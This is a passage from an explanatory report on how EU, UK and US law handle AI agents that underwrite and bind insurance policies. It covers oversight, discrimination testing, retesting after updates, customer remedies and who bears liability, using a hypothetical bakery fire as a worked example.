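The *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, explains how these laws apply to AI that is neither banned nor high-risk, which includes the bakery's agent. EIOPA advises national supervisors to expect insurers to assess each system's likely impact and set controls to match. The factors include how autonomously the system can act, how many customers it affects, whether it deals with them directly and whether the law makes the insurance compulsory. An agent that sells car insurance without a human decision would rate highly on all four.

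The opinion makes the insurer ultimately responsible for the AI it uses, including systems that an outside company built. The insurer can outsource some of the oversight work, but it remains responsible. Board members are responsible for the overall use of AI and need to know enough about it.

EIOPA's opinion treats human oversight as one of six areas of control and doesn't ask for a person to approve each decision. More human oversight can compensate where an insurer can't fully explain how a system works. By that reasoning, an AI agent that judges inspection reports needs more supervision than an engine that applies fixed rules. Customers can also ask how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them. The opinion doesn't limit this to natural persons, so it partly covers a bakery owned by a company, which the GDPR leaves out.

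EIOPA's examples of good records are less useful. They cover the reasons for using AI, the training data, the code, the testing and the staff involved. They don't include a log of what an agent read and did in a particular sale, so a supervisor investigating the bakery's case couldn't use them to find out how the agent handled page six. EIOPA presents the list only as an illustration, and took it from a 2021 report, written when insurers mostly used predictive models.

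The trade association Insurance Europe questioned EIOPA's statement, in the draft, that the opinion sets no new requirements, and warned that extra obligations could hamper innovation. EIOPA is formally right, because an opinion can't create law. But the opinion tells supervisors what to expect of insurers, and an insurer that ignores those expectations is taking a risk, so the industry's suspicion is understandable. EIOPA plans to review how supervisors are using the opinion once two years have passed since its publication, which would be in August 2027.

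EIOPA doesn't appear to have issued guidance specifically on AI agents. Its main work on them in 2026 was part of a survey of 347 insurers in 25 countries. EIOPA (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage, and that 64% of the uses were internal tools. It expected autonomous agents to affect dealings with customers more in the medium term. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the findings, systems that support human decisions are common, and more autonomous ones are increasing. About half of the insurers (49%) had a policy on AI, up from a quarter in 2023.

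*EIOPA's Third IDD Report* (Lehtmets, 2026) states that digital selling in Europe is concentrated on simple products such as car and travel insurance. If AI agents are first used for the same products, those that bind policies without a human decision will mostly sell insurance that the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover, and EIOPA's opinion will matter more for these agents than Article 14 of the Act.

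### British rules on data and conduct

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* sets out. For most automated decisions, an insurer no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it must tell the customer about the decision and let them respond, get a person to intervene, and contest the result. Health data still has tighter limits, although a provision for insurance in British law can help an insurer meet them.

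The UK text, *Automated individual decision-making*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This is a better test than whether a person was present, because an underwriter who approves 2,000 policies in a day, at 10.8 seconds each, would struggle to show meaningful involvement. If a decision is solely automated, the consequence is now milder than in the EU, because the insurer only has to provide the safeguards.

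The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has a broader rule called the Consumer Duty. Since 2023 the Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. In general insurance, it also covers most small businesses, so the bakery is protected even if a company owns it.

The UK's Consumer Duty applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Firms must monitor the results their customers get, a requirement that suits AI agents because one recurring error can affect hundreds of sales. Given the published tests of AI underwriters, an agent's misreading of a report would probably count as foreseeable.

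In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer rules apply to AI, and how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use. In November the FCA told firms using AI agents to put consumers first and communicate transparently (Simms, 2026, *FCA warns on danger of agentic AI blurring boundaries*). The FCA also described good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). An insurer that already has an authority letter for its software, with caps and a stop switch, is well placed to show such limits.

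### Named senior managers

Senior managers of insurers, banks and many other financial firms need approval from British regulators. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Larger insurers generally have an approved chief underwriting officer, who would be the obvious person to question about the bakery.

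A banking case shows how this can work when software fails. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use them properly for weeks. In 2023, five years after the failure, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its outsourcing properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. He could be held responsible without handling any customer's account himself.

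The FCA has also applied personal accountability further down the hierarchy in trading firms. A firm has had to certify that anyone who approves the use of a trading algorithm, or a material change to one, is fit to do so. Insurers have no equivalent rule for software that binds policies. Extending the rule to them would be fairly cheap, and a named person would then have to approve each important update, including a change of model.

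### A human afterwards or a person in charge

Insurers can still use both methods when nobody approves individual policies, but the two catch different mistakes. Suppose an AI agent handles 2,000 personal applications a day and refuses 5% of them. If a tenth of the 100 refused customers contest the decision, an underwriter taking 20 minutes over each case can review all ten in under three and a half hours. That workload is manageable, and the underwriter spends the time on cases where a customer has a reason to think something went wrong.

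If 2% of the 1,900 daily acceptances are mistakes, the agent wrongly binds 38 policies a day. Those customers have no reason to contest the decision until they have a loss, so a right to human review after the decision gives them almost no protection.

The right could also become expensive for insurers. A customer's own AI agent can contest a refusal at almost no cost. If all 100 refused customers used such agents to contest automatically, the reviews would take over 33 hours a day, enough work for six underwriters. An insurer might then use another AI system to draft the answers, and the person signing them would face the same pressure as any other hurried reviewer.

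A named senior manager can be responsible for both the 38 bad policies and the 100 refusals, whether the customers are companies or individuals. The regulator doesn't have to wait for a customer to complain before asking the manager what limits the agent had, how the firm tested it, what the daily sample found and who could switch it off. This method is therefore much better suited to unattended binding, and it stays effective as the number of sales grows.

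Holding a manager personally responsible also has weaknesses. The regulator must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, and no one has yet established what those are for an AI agent. A manager who set sensible limits and read the reports may have a complete defence even if the agent keeps issuing 38 bad policies a day. A firm could also give the title to somebody who has no real control over the software but will take the blame. EU law is weaker here than British law, because it places more of the responsibility on the board as a group.

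The named manager could oversee the agent better if the firm had to send them the results of every successful challenge. If customers overturn 30 refusals in a month because the agent misread the same phrase in their documents, it has probably accepted other people because of the same misreading. The manager could then order a search of the accepted files before any of those people had a fire.

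## Protecting customers and deciding who pays after a wrong decision

The bakery's owner got a policy that the insurer should have refused. In other cases, software wrongly turns customers away or charges them too much. A wrong decision by an AI agent can harm a customer in four main ways, and American law deals with each separately.

| Harm | Main US protections | Does a person have to decide? |
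|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Notices and reasons | Mostly only for some health insurance decisions |
| Unfair price | Filed rates and bans on unfair discrimination | No |
| Unsuitable cover | Best-interest rules for annuities, replacement rules for life insurance | A producer often has duties, but an insurer can take them on |
| Cover that the insurer later disputes | Limits on cancelling and contesting policies | No |

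### Refusals and the reasons for them

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an insurer uses a consumer report, such as a credit report or a record of past claims. If the insurer refuses or cancels household insurance, or charges more for it, even partly because of the report, it must notify the customer. Software can make the decision and send the notice, which must name the agency that supplied the report, state that the agency didn't make the decision, and explain how to get a free copy and dispute errors.

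The "even partly" test is hard to apply to an AI agent because nobody may know how much weight the agent gave a credit score. The safest approach is to send the notice whenever the agent read a report and the customer got a worse result.

The Act doesn't require the insurer to explain its reasoning, but some states do, and New York applied this requirement to AI in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) explains that insurers must tell applicants in advance if they use AI in underwriting or pricing, and must also tell them that they can ask which data led to the decision. After an adverse decision, the insurer must disclose all the information it relied on and where it came from. If a life insurer's AI process doesn't approve an applicant and the applicant must then go through traditional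 underwriting, the insurer has 15 days to send written reasons. Alston & Bird add that the department wouldn't accept the system being a black box as an excuse for vague reasons.

A language model can always produce a plausible reason for a decision, but it may not be the real one. Suppose an agent refuses to insure a house and gives the old roof as the reason. The insurer can change the roof's age in the file and run the application again. If the agent still refuses, a customer who spends $15,000 on a new roof may still not get coverage.

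The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to life, private car and health insurers that use outside consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, or models that rely on such data. These insurers must give people enough information to take "meaningful action" after an adverse decision. When a health insurer uses such data or models to help decide whether to deny or change a request for care, a doctor or other provider must be ultimately responsible for the decision.

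The regulation doesn't cover the bakery's policy, and it may not cover an AI agent that reads only what the applicant sends. New York's letter covers AI whether or not it uses outside data, according to Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024). The letter could protect a bakery whose owner is a sole proprietor.

A broader Colorado law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces the state's earlier AI Act, which never took effect (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). The new law gives people a right to "meaningful human review" of an adverse automated decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. Signing off denials in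 batches would clearly not meet this definition.

But the law treats insurers subject to Colorado's insurance AI statute as already compliant in their insurance business, and Regulation 10-1-1 contains no general right to human review. So customers will be able to ask for a person to reconsider if a lender's software refuses them a loan, but they probably won't have that right if an insurer's software refuses them car insurance. The law lets the insurance commissioner write new rules on notices, which would help customers understand a refusal but not necessarily get a person to review it.

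### How an AI agent can cause an unfair price

Insurers may charge more for a higher risk, but state law forbids unfair discrimination, which traditionally means charging different prices to people who present the same risk. States also ban the use of certain characteristics, though the list varies by state and type of insurance. Colorado's list includes race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and gender identity, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021).

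An AI agent can make a premium unfair even when a rating engine calculates it from filed rates. If the agent tends to classify houses as poorly maintained when the owner writes in broken English, those owners will pay the filed rate for poorly maintained houses.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act can apply to prices too. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a new customer's first premium can count as an increase if it is higher than it would have been without the credit report. An insurer can check this by rerunning the quote without the report.

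### Comparing outcomes between groups

New York expects insurers to test for unfair discrimination in three steps, as Debevoise explains. The insurer first checks whether its AI or outside data produces disproportionately bad results for similar customers or for a protected group. If so, it looks for a legitimate explanation. If it finds one, it still has to search for a less discriminatory method that would meet its business needs.

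Suppose an AI agent decides 1,400 applications for home insurance, 1,000 from Group A and 400 from Group B.

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Modern wiring | 760 of 800 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Old wiring | 140 of 200 (70%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| All applications | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |

One of the measures New York suggests is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's acceptance rate by the other's:

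Adverse impact ratio = 70% ÷ 90% = 0.78

US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. New York leaves insurers to set their own thresholds, but a 20-point gap across 1,400 applications is far too large to be due to chance.

Old wiring is a legitimate reason for caution and is more common in Group B, but it explains only part of the gap. If the agent had accepted Group B's houses with old wiring at the same 70% rate as Group A's, it would have accepted 330 of the 400 applications, or 82.5%. Wiring therefore accounts for 7.5 points of the gap, which leaves 12.5 points unexplained.

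An employee then reads the refused files and finds that the agent treats Spanish-language electrical certificates as missing. That isn't a legitimate explanation, so the insurer has to fix the fault and start the test again. Even if the ratio rises to 0.92, the insurer may still have to consider alternatives for any remaining gap, such as asking for an electrician's inspection of houses with old wiring instead of refusing them.

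Most insurers don't know their customers' race. New York lets them infer a person's group by accepted statistical methods and doesn't expect them to collect more data. A 2023 draft rule from the Colorado Division of Insurance would have had life insurers estimate race from names and locations. These estimates are often wrong, and the errors make gaps between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group belonged to the other, the 90% and 70% acceptance rates would appear as 86% and 74%. The ratio between them would rise from 0.78 to 0.86, so an insurer with a threshold of 0.8 might not investigate.

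Colorado has not adopted testing rules. In a bulletin reissued on June 10, 2026, the state told insurers they needn't describe such tests in their annual reports until it adopts rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Insurers must have a framework for detecting racial discrimination, but the state hasn't specified how they should measure it. The ban on unfair discrimination still applies.

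AI agents need extra tests for two reasons. An agent may give different answers to identical applications, as the models in Snorkel's experiments did on repeated runs. New York's first step covers similar customers as well as protected groups, so this inconsistency could be a problem even if it affects every group equally. An agent also chooses its own follow-up questions. If it asks Group B for more documents, more applicants in that group may give up, and a test that counts only finished applications would miss them.

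### What to retest when the software changes

According to Debevoise, New York expects insurers to test a system before using it, at least annually after that, and whenever they make a material change. Colorado's regulation requires insurers to keep an inventory with version control and to explain material changes in writing. The annual report to the state must give the title and qualifications of each person responsible for compliance, and an officer must sign it.

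It isn't obvious whether adding a sentence to an agent's prompt counts as a material change. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 exempts most insurers, but its definition is sensible. A new version is a "material update" if the developer knows or should know that it is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance for its intended use. Under that definition, a one-word change to a prompt, such as replacing "may" with "must", could matter more than thousands of lines of new code.

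The law also requires developers to tell businesses that use their systems about material updates. The exemption covers insurers and their affiliates, so a supplier that sells underwriting software to them probably still has this duty. A company that offers only a general-purpose language model may not have it.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Decisions on all types of application, and the comparison between groups |
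| New tool for reading documents | Scans, photographs, other languages and missing pages |
| Higher binding limit | Larger risks and attempts to exceed the limit |
| New rating table | Prices, and differences in price between groups |
| Supplier's new model | Everything |

An insurer can measure the effect of an update by running several hundred old applications through both versions. If an update alters 1% of decisions, a set of 300 applications has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered decision. The insurer should also run the old version twice, since some decisions may change without any update. The insurer can't make these comparisons if the supplier replaces the model without notice, so the contract should let the insurer stay on a fixed version until it has finished testing.

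### Cover that doesn't suit the customer

The strictest suitability rules are for annuities, which people buy mainly to save for retirement or to turn savings into income. Nearly every state has adopted a version of an NAIC model regulation that requires a producer who recommends an annuity to act in the customer's best interest. The producer must consider facts such as the customer's age, income and need for ready cash. If no producer is involved, the insurer counts as the producer. The regulation therefore avoids a gap in the licensing rules, which let an insurer sell through software without a licensed producer.

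The insurer also has to review recommendations before it issues an annuity. But the regulation allows electronic screening that sends only selected cases for further review, so an insurer's software could recommend an annuity and then approve its own recommendation. If the same model does both, it may repeat its mistake in the review.

New York has a similar best-interest rule for life insurance. In other states, customers rely more on rules about replacing one policy with another. Under the NAIC's model regulation, a producer who sells a replacement policy must give the customer a notice about the risks, which both of them sign. The customer has 30 days to return the new policy for a full refund. Insurers that sell directly have separate duties, including sending a notice. The refund is little help to a customer who has already dropped the old policy and is now too ill to get another.

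Home and business insurance have no general suitability rule. In most states, an ordinary insurance agent has to obtain the cover a customer asks for but doesn't have to recommend more. The agent can owe a broader duty if they claim special expertise and the customer relies on it. A firm could take on this broader duty if its chatbot promises to "make sure you're fully protected". If the bakery's owner had asked whether the policy would pay for lost trade and the AI agent had wrongly said yes, the owner could have based a claim on the false answer alone, even without a suitability rule.

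### Cover that the insurer disputes later

An insurer may need weeks to end a policy, even one it sold in two minutes. In many states, it can cancel a new property policy for almost any lawful reason during the first 60 days, usually with 10 to 30 days' notice. After that, it needs a reason on the state's list, such as unpaid premium or a serious false statement. Separate rules apply when an insurer refuses to renew a policy. Colorado requires 45 days' notice by first-class mail for many business policies, including fire insurance, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 10-4-110*.

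These limits protect customers from losing cover suddenly, but they don't stop an insurer from waiting until a claim to check an application properly. Critics call this post-claims underwriting, and several states restrict it, mostly in health and long-term care insurance. AI agents could make it more tempting, because an insurer could accept applications after a quick check, then use a more careful agent to search the same files for false answers whenever someone claims. Regulators could discourage this by requiring the insurer to make the same checks at both stages, or by preventing it from relying on a contradiction that was already in its files when it sold the policy.

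Customers can complain to their state's insurance department without paying a lawyer. In New York, insurers must keep records of complaints about AI and show them to the department on request. Complaints are good evidence of refusals and high prices, but poor evidence of unsuitable or disputed cover, which customers seldom notice before a loss.

### Undoing a policy without harming the customer

Suppose the bakery's insurer discovers its mistake two weeks after the policy starts and before the fire. It could probably cancel with notice and refund the unused premium. That may still leave the owner worse off than a refusal in July would have. The owner may have let an earlier policy expire, and the bakery's lease or mortgage may require insurance. The next insurer will probably ask whether anyone has ever cancelled the owner's cover, and may charge more if so.

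A fair repair process would put the cost of the mistake on the firms that made it:

1. The insurer stops the agent from binding similar risks, keeps the logs and searches for other customers affected by the same error.
2. If a customer has already had a loss, the insurer pays it as though the policy had been correct.
3. If there has been no loss, an employee explains the mistake to the customer. The employee needs authority to offer a solution, not just deliver the news.
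4. The insurer offers to keep the policy in force if the customer can fix the problem, and helps with the cost.
5. If the risk can't be fixed, the insurer helps the customer find other cover and doesn't end the old policy until the new one starts.
6. The insurer confirms in writing that it won't use the mistake against the customer later.

The fourth step can save the insurer money. If a building with a recalled panel has a 1 in 100 chance of a $300,000 fire each year, the expected cost is $3,000 a year. If an electrician charges $2,500 for a new panel, the insurer could pay the whole bill and expect to recover it within a year. The insurer should check with the regulator first, because states limit the gifts and discounts that insurers can offer. In 2020 the NAIC changed its model law to allow more services that help prevent losses.

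Wrong decisions are harder to correct in life insurance. The 50-year-old who dropped a $500,000 policy after an AI agent missed an abnormal heart test may be unable to get it back. To leave the customer no worse off, the new insurer would have to keep the new policy in force and give up its right to contest it over that test. It would cost the insurer less to check the file again before telling customers that they can safely drop their old policies.

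Cancellation rules generally don't require such a process. An insurer might worry that generous treatment would attract dishonest applicants, so it could reasonably exclude anyone who lied or tried to manipulate the agent.

### Who pays for the bakery's fire

The bakery's insurer ran its own AI agent, so it would pay the $300,000 claim and could recover money only from its software supplier. More firms would be involved if the insurer had delegated the work. For example, an MGA might have run the agent, a local producer might have introduced the bakery, and a software vendor might have supplied the system.

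The insurer still pays the owner, who shouldn't have to wait while the firms argue. It then claims against the MGA for binding a risk that the underwriting guidelines excluded. The contract between the two firms probably contains an indemnity, a promise by one firm to cover another's losses from certain causes. Without the mistake, the insurer would have had neither the claim nor the $4,200 premium, so its loss is $295,800.

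The insurer could also sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that the MGA failed to take reasonable care. The MGA might answer that it had tested the agent well and that human underwriters also misread reports. A clear breach of the guidelines is easier to prove than negligence. The MGA's best defence may be that the insurer had approved the agent, received reports showing similar mistakes and let the agent continue.

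The producer forwarded a complete inspection report, so it probably owes nothing for the fire. It would be more likely to owe something if it had told the insurer that an electrician had replaced the panel. If it had promised the owner that the policy covered lost business, it could owe the owner for that separate loss.

The MGA will try to recover its loss from the vendor. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees, which might be $60,000 here. The MGA could try to avoid the cap by suing for negligence, but many American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract already covers. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes another likely defense, in which the developer says the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. The vendor could use that defense against an MGA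 that let an agent bind $1 million of cover without checking for unanswered questions.

The MGA's errors and omissions insurance, which covers a firm's liability for professional mistakes, could pay most of the rest. The following figures assume a $25,000 deductible, a high enough limit and a full $60,000 recovery from the vendor, and ignore legal costs.

| Who bears the loss | Normal errors and omissions cover | Policy that excludes AI |
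|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0 | $0, if the MGA can pay |
| MGA | $25,000 | $235,800 |
| MGA's errors and omissions insurer | $210,800 | $0 |
| Vendor | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Producer | $0 | $0 |

With the exclusion, a small MGA might go bankrupt, especially if the agent had made the same mistake on many buildings. The insurer would then bear whatever the MGA couldn't pay.

Regulatory penalties are separate from compensation. Under Colorado's regulation, the state can fine an insurer, order it to stop a practice, or suspend or revoke its licence. An insurer can't pass the loss of its licence on to a supplier, and firms often can't insure against fines. But an ordinary mistake in accepting a risk may not break any rule, so there might be no penalty in the bakery's case.

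Discrimination claims follow different rules in Colorado. Under Senate Bill 26-189, a court must divide fault between the developer and the business that used the system. A contract term that would make one of them pay for the other's unlawful discrimination is generally void. This should stop a powerful AI supplier from using standard terms to push all the liability onto a small MGA. It wouldn't affect the dispute over the bakery's panel, which doesn't involve discrimination.

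### Errors and omissions insurance and AI exclusions

Errors and omissions insurance has gaps even without an AI exclusion. Policies often exclude liability that a firm accepted by contract and wouldn't otherwise have. An MGA that promises to pay for every mistake, including ones made without negligence, may have promised more than its insurance covers. An insurer's own errors and omissions policy usually excludes claims the insurer owes under policies it sold, so that policy wouldn't pay for the bakery's fire if the insurer had run the agent itself.

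Cyber insurance is unlikely to help either, because nobody hacked the bakery's agent. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, notes that an AI agent can cause large losses through flawed reasoning without any security breach. Zhu expects firms to need several kinds of policy, with agreed rules for dividing a loss between the policies.

Many existing policies don't mention AI, which leaves their cover unclear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies and that insurers haven't priced it. The lead author's employer sells insurance for AI agents, so it benefits if businesses doubt their existing cover. But the ambiguity is real, and insurers are starting to remove it. Research by the broker Willis, cited by Rosanes, found that professional liability insurers were moving during 2025 from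 policies that didn't address AI to ones that expressly addressed or excluded it.

The best-known AI exclusions would probably matter little to the MGA. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), they apply to general liability insurance, which covers matters such as injuries and property damage. An MGA that bound the wrong policy would normally face a claim for financial loss, which falls under errors and omissions insurance.

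An exclusion from the insurer Berkley is more serious because it is meant for errors and omissions policies, among others. It applies to the use or development of AI, content created with AI, and breaches of legal duties related to AI. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) quotes wording that bars claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" AI. Courts usually read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only some causal connection. A claim over the agent's note about the panel would easily meet that test. A producer who used AI only to summarise the inspection report might also lose cover, even if a person made the final mistake.

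Some cases may depend on how generative AI is defined. The ISO forms define it as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That would include a language model but not a rating engine that follows fixed rules. If a sale used both, the firms could dispute which one caused the loss.

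Insurers have some reason to exclude AI. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers, so one faulty update could cause claims from hundreds of firms at once. They recommend that insurers offer clear cover for AI agents but exclude, for now, risks such as failures at those providers. The exclusion would protect the errors and omissions insurer, but an MGA could still go bankrupt after a faulty update it couldn't have prevented.

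An insurer that delegates binding to an MGA should therefore read the MGA's errors and omissions policy, not just check its limit. The safest wording would state that the policy covers mistakes by AI agents that underwrite and bind. The insurer should reread the policy at each renewal, because the new terms can remove cover the MGA had when it launched the agent.

### No known dispute over a policy bound by an AI agent

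The accounts of AI litigation by Insurance Journal and Rosanes include no public dispute over a policy that an AI agent bound. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, said in July 2026 that most AI lawsuits had concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. She knew of no leading case on how courts would interpret the new exclusions, and she expected errors and omissions insurance to be among the first areas where insurers and customers dispute them.

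The lack of known cases is weak evidence that AI agents bind policies correctly. Few insurers let them do it, and most wrongly bound policies will end without a claim. Insurers and MGAs often settle disputes privately or through arbitration. The first public case may come from a customer whose insurer refused a claim, because that customer has little reason to keep the dispute quiet.
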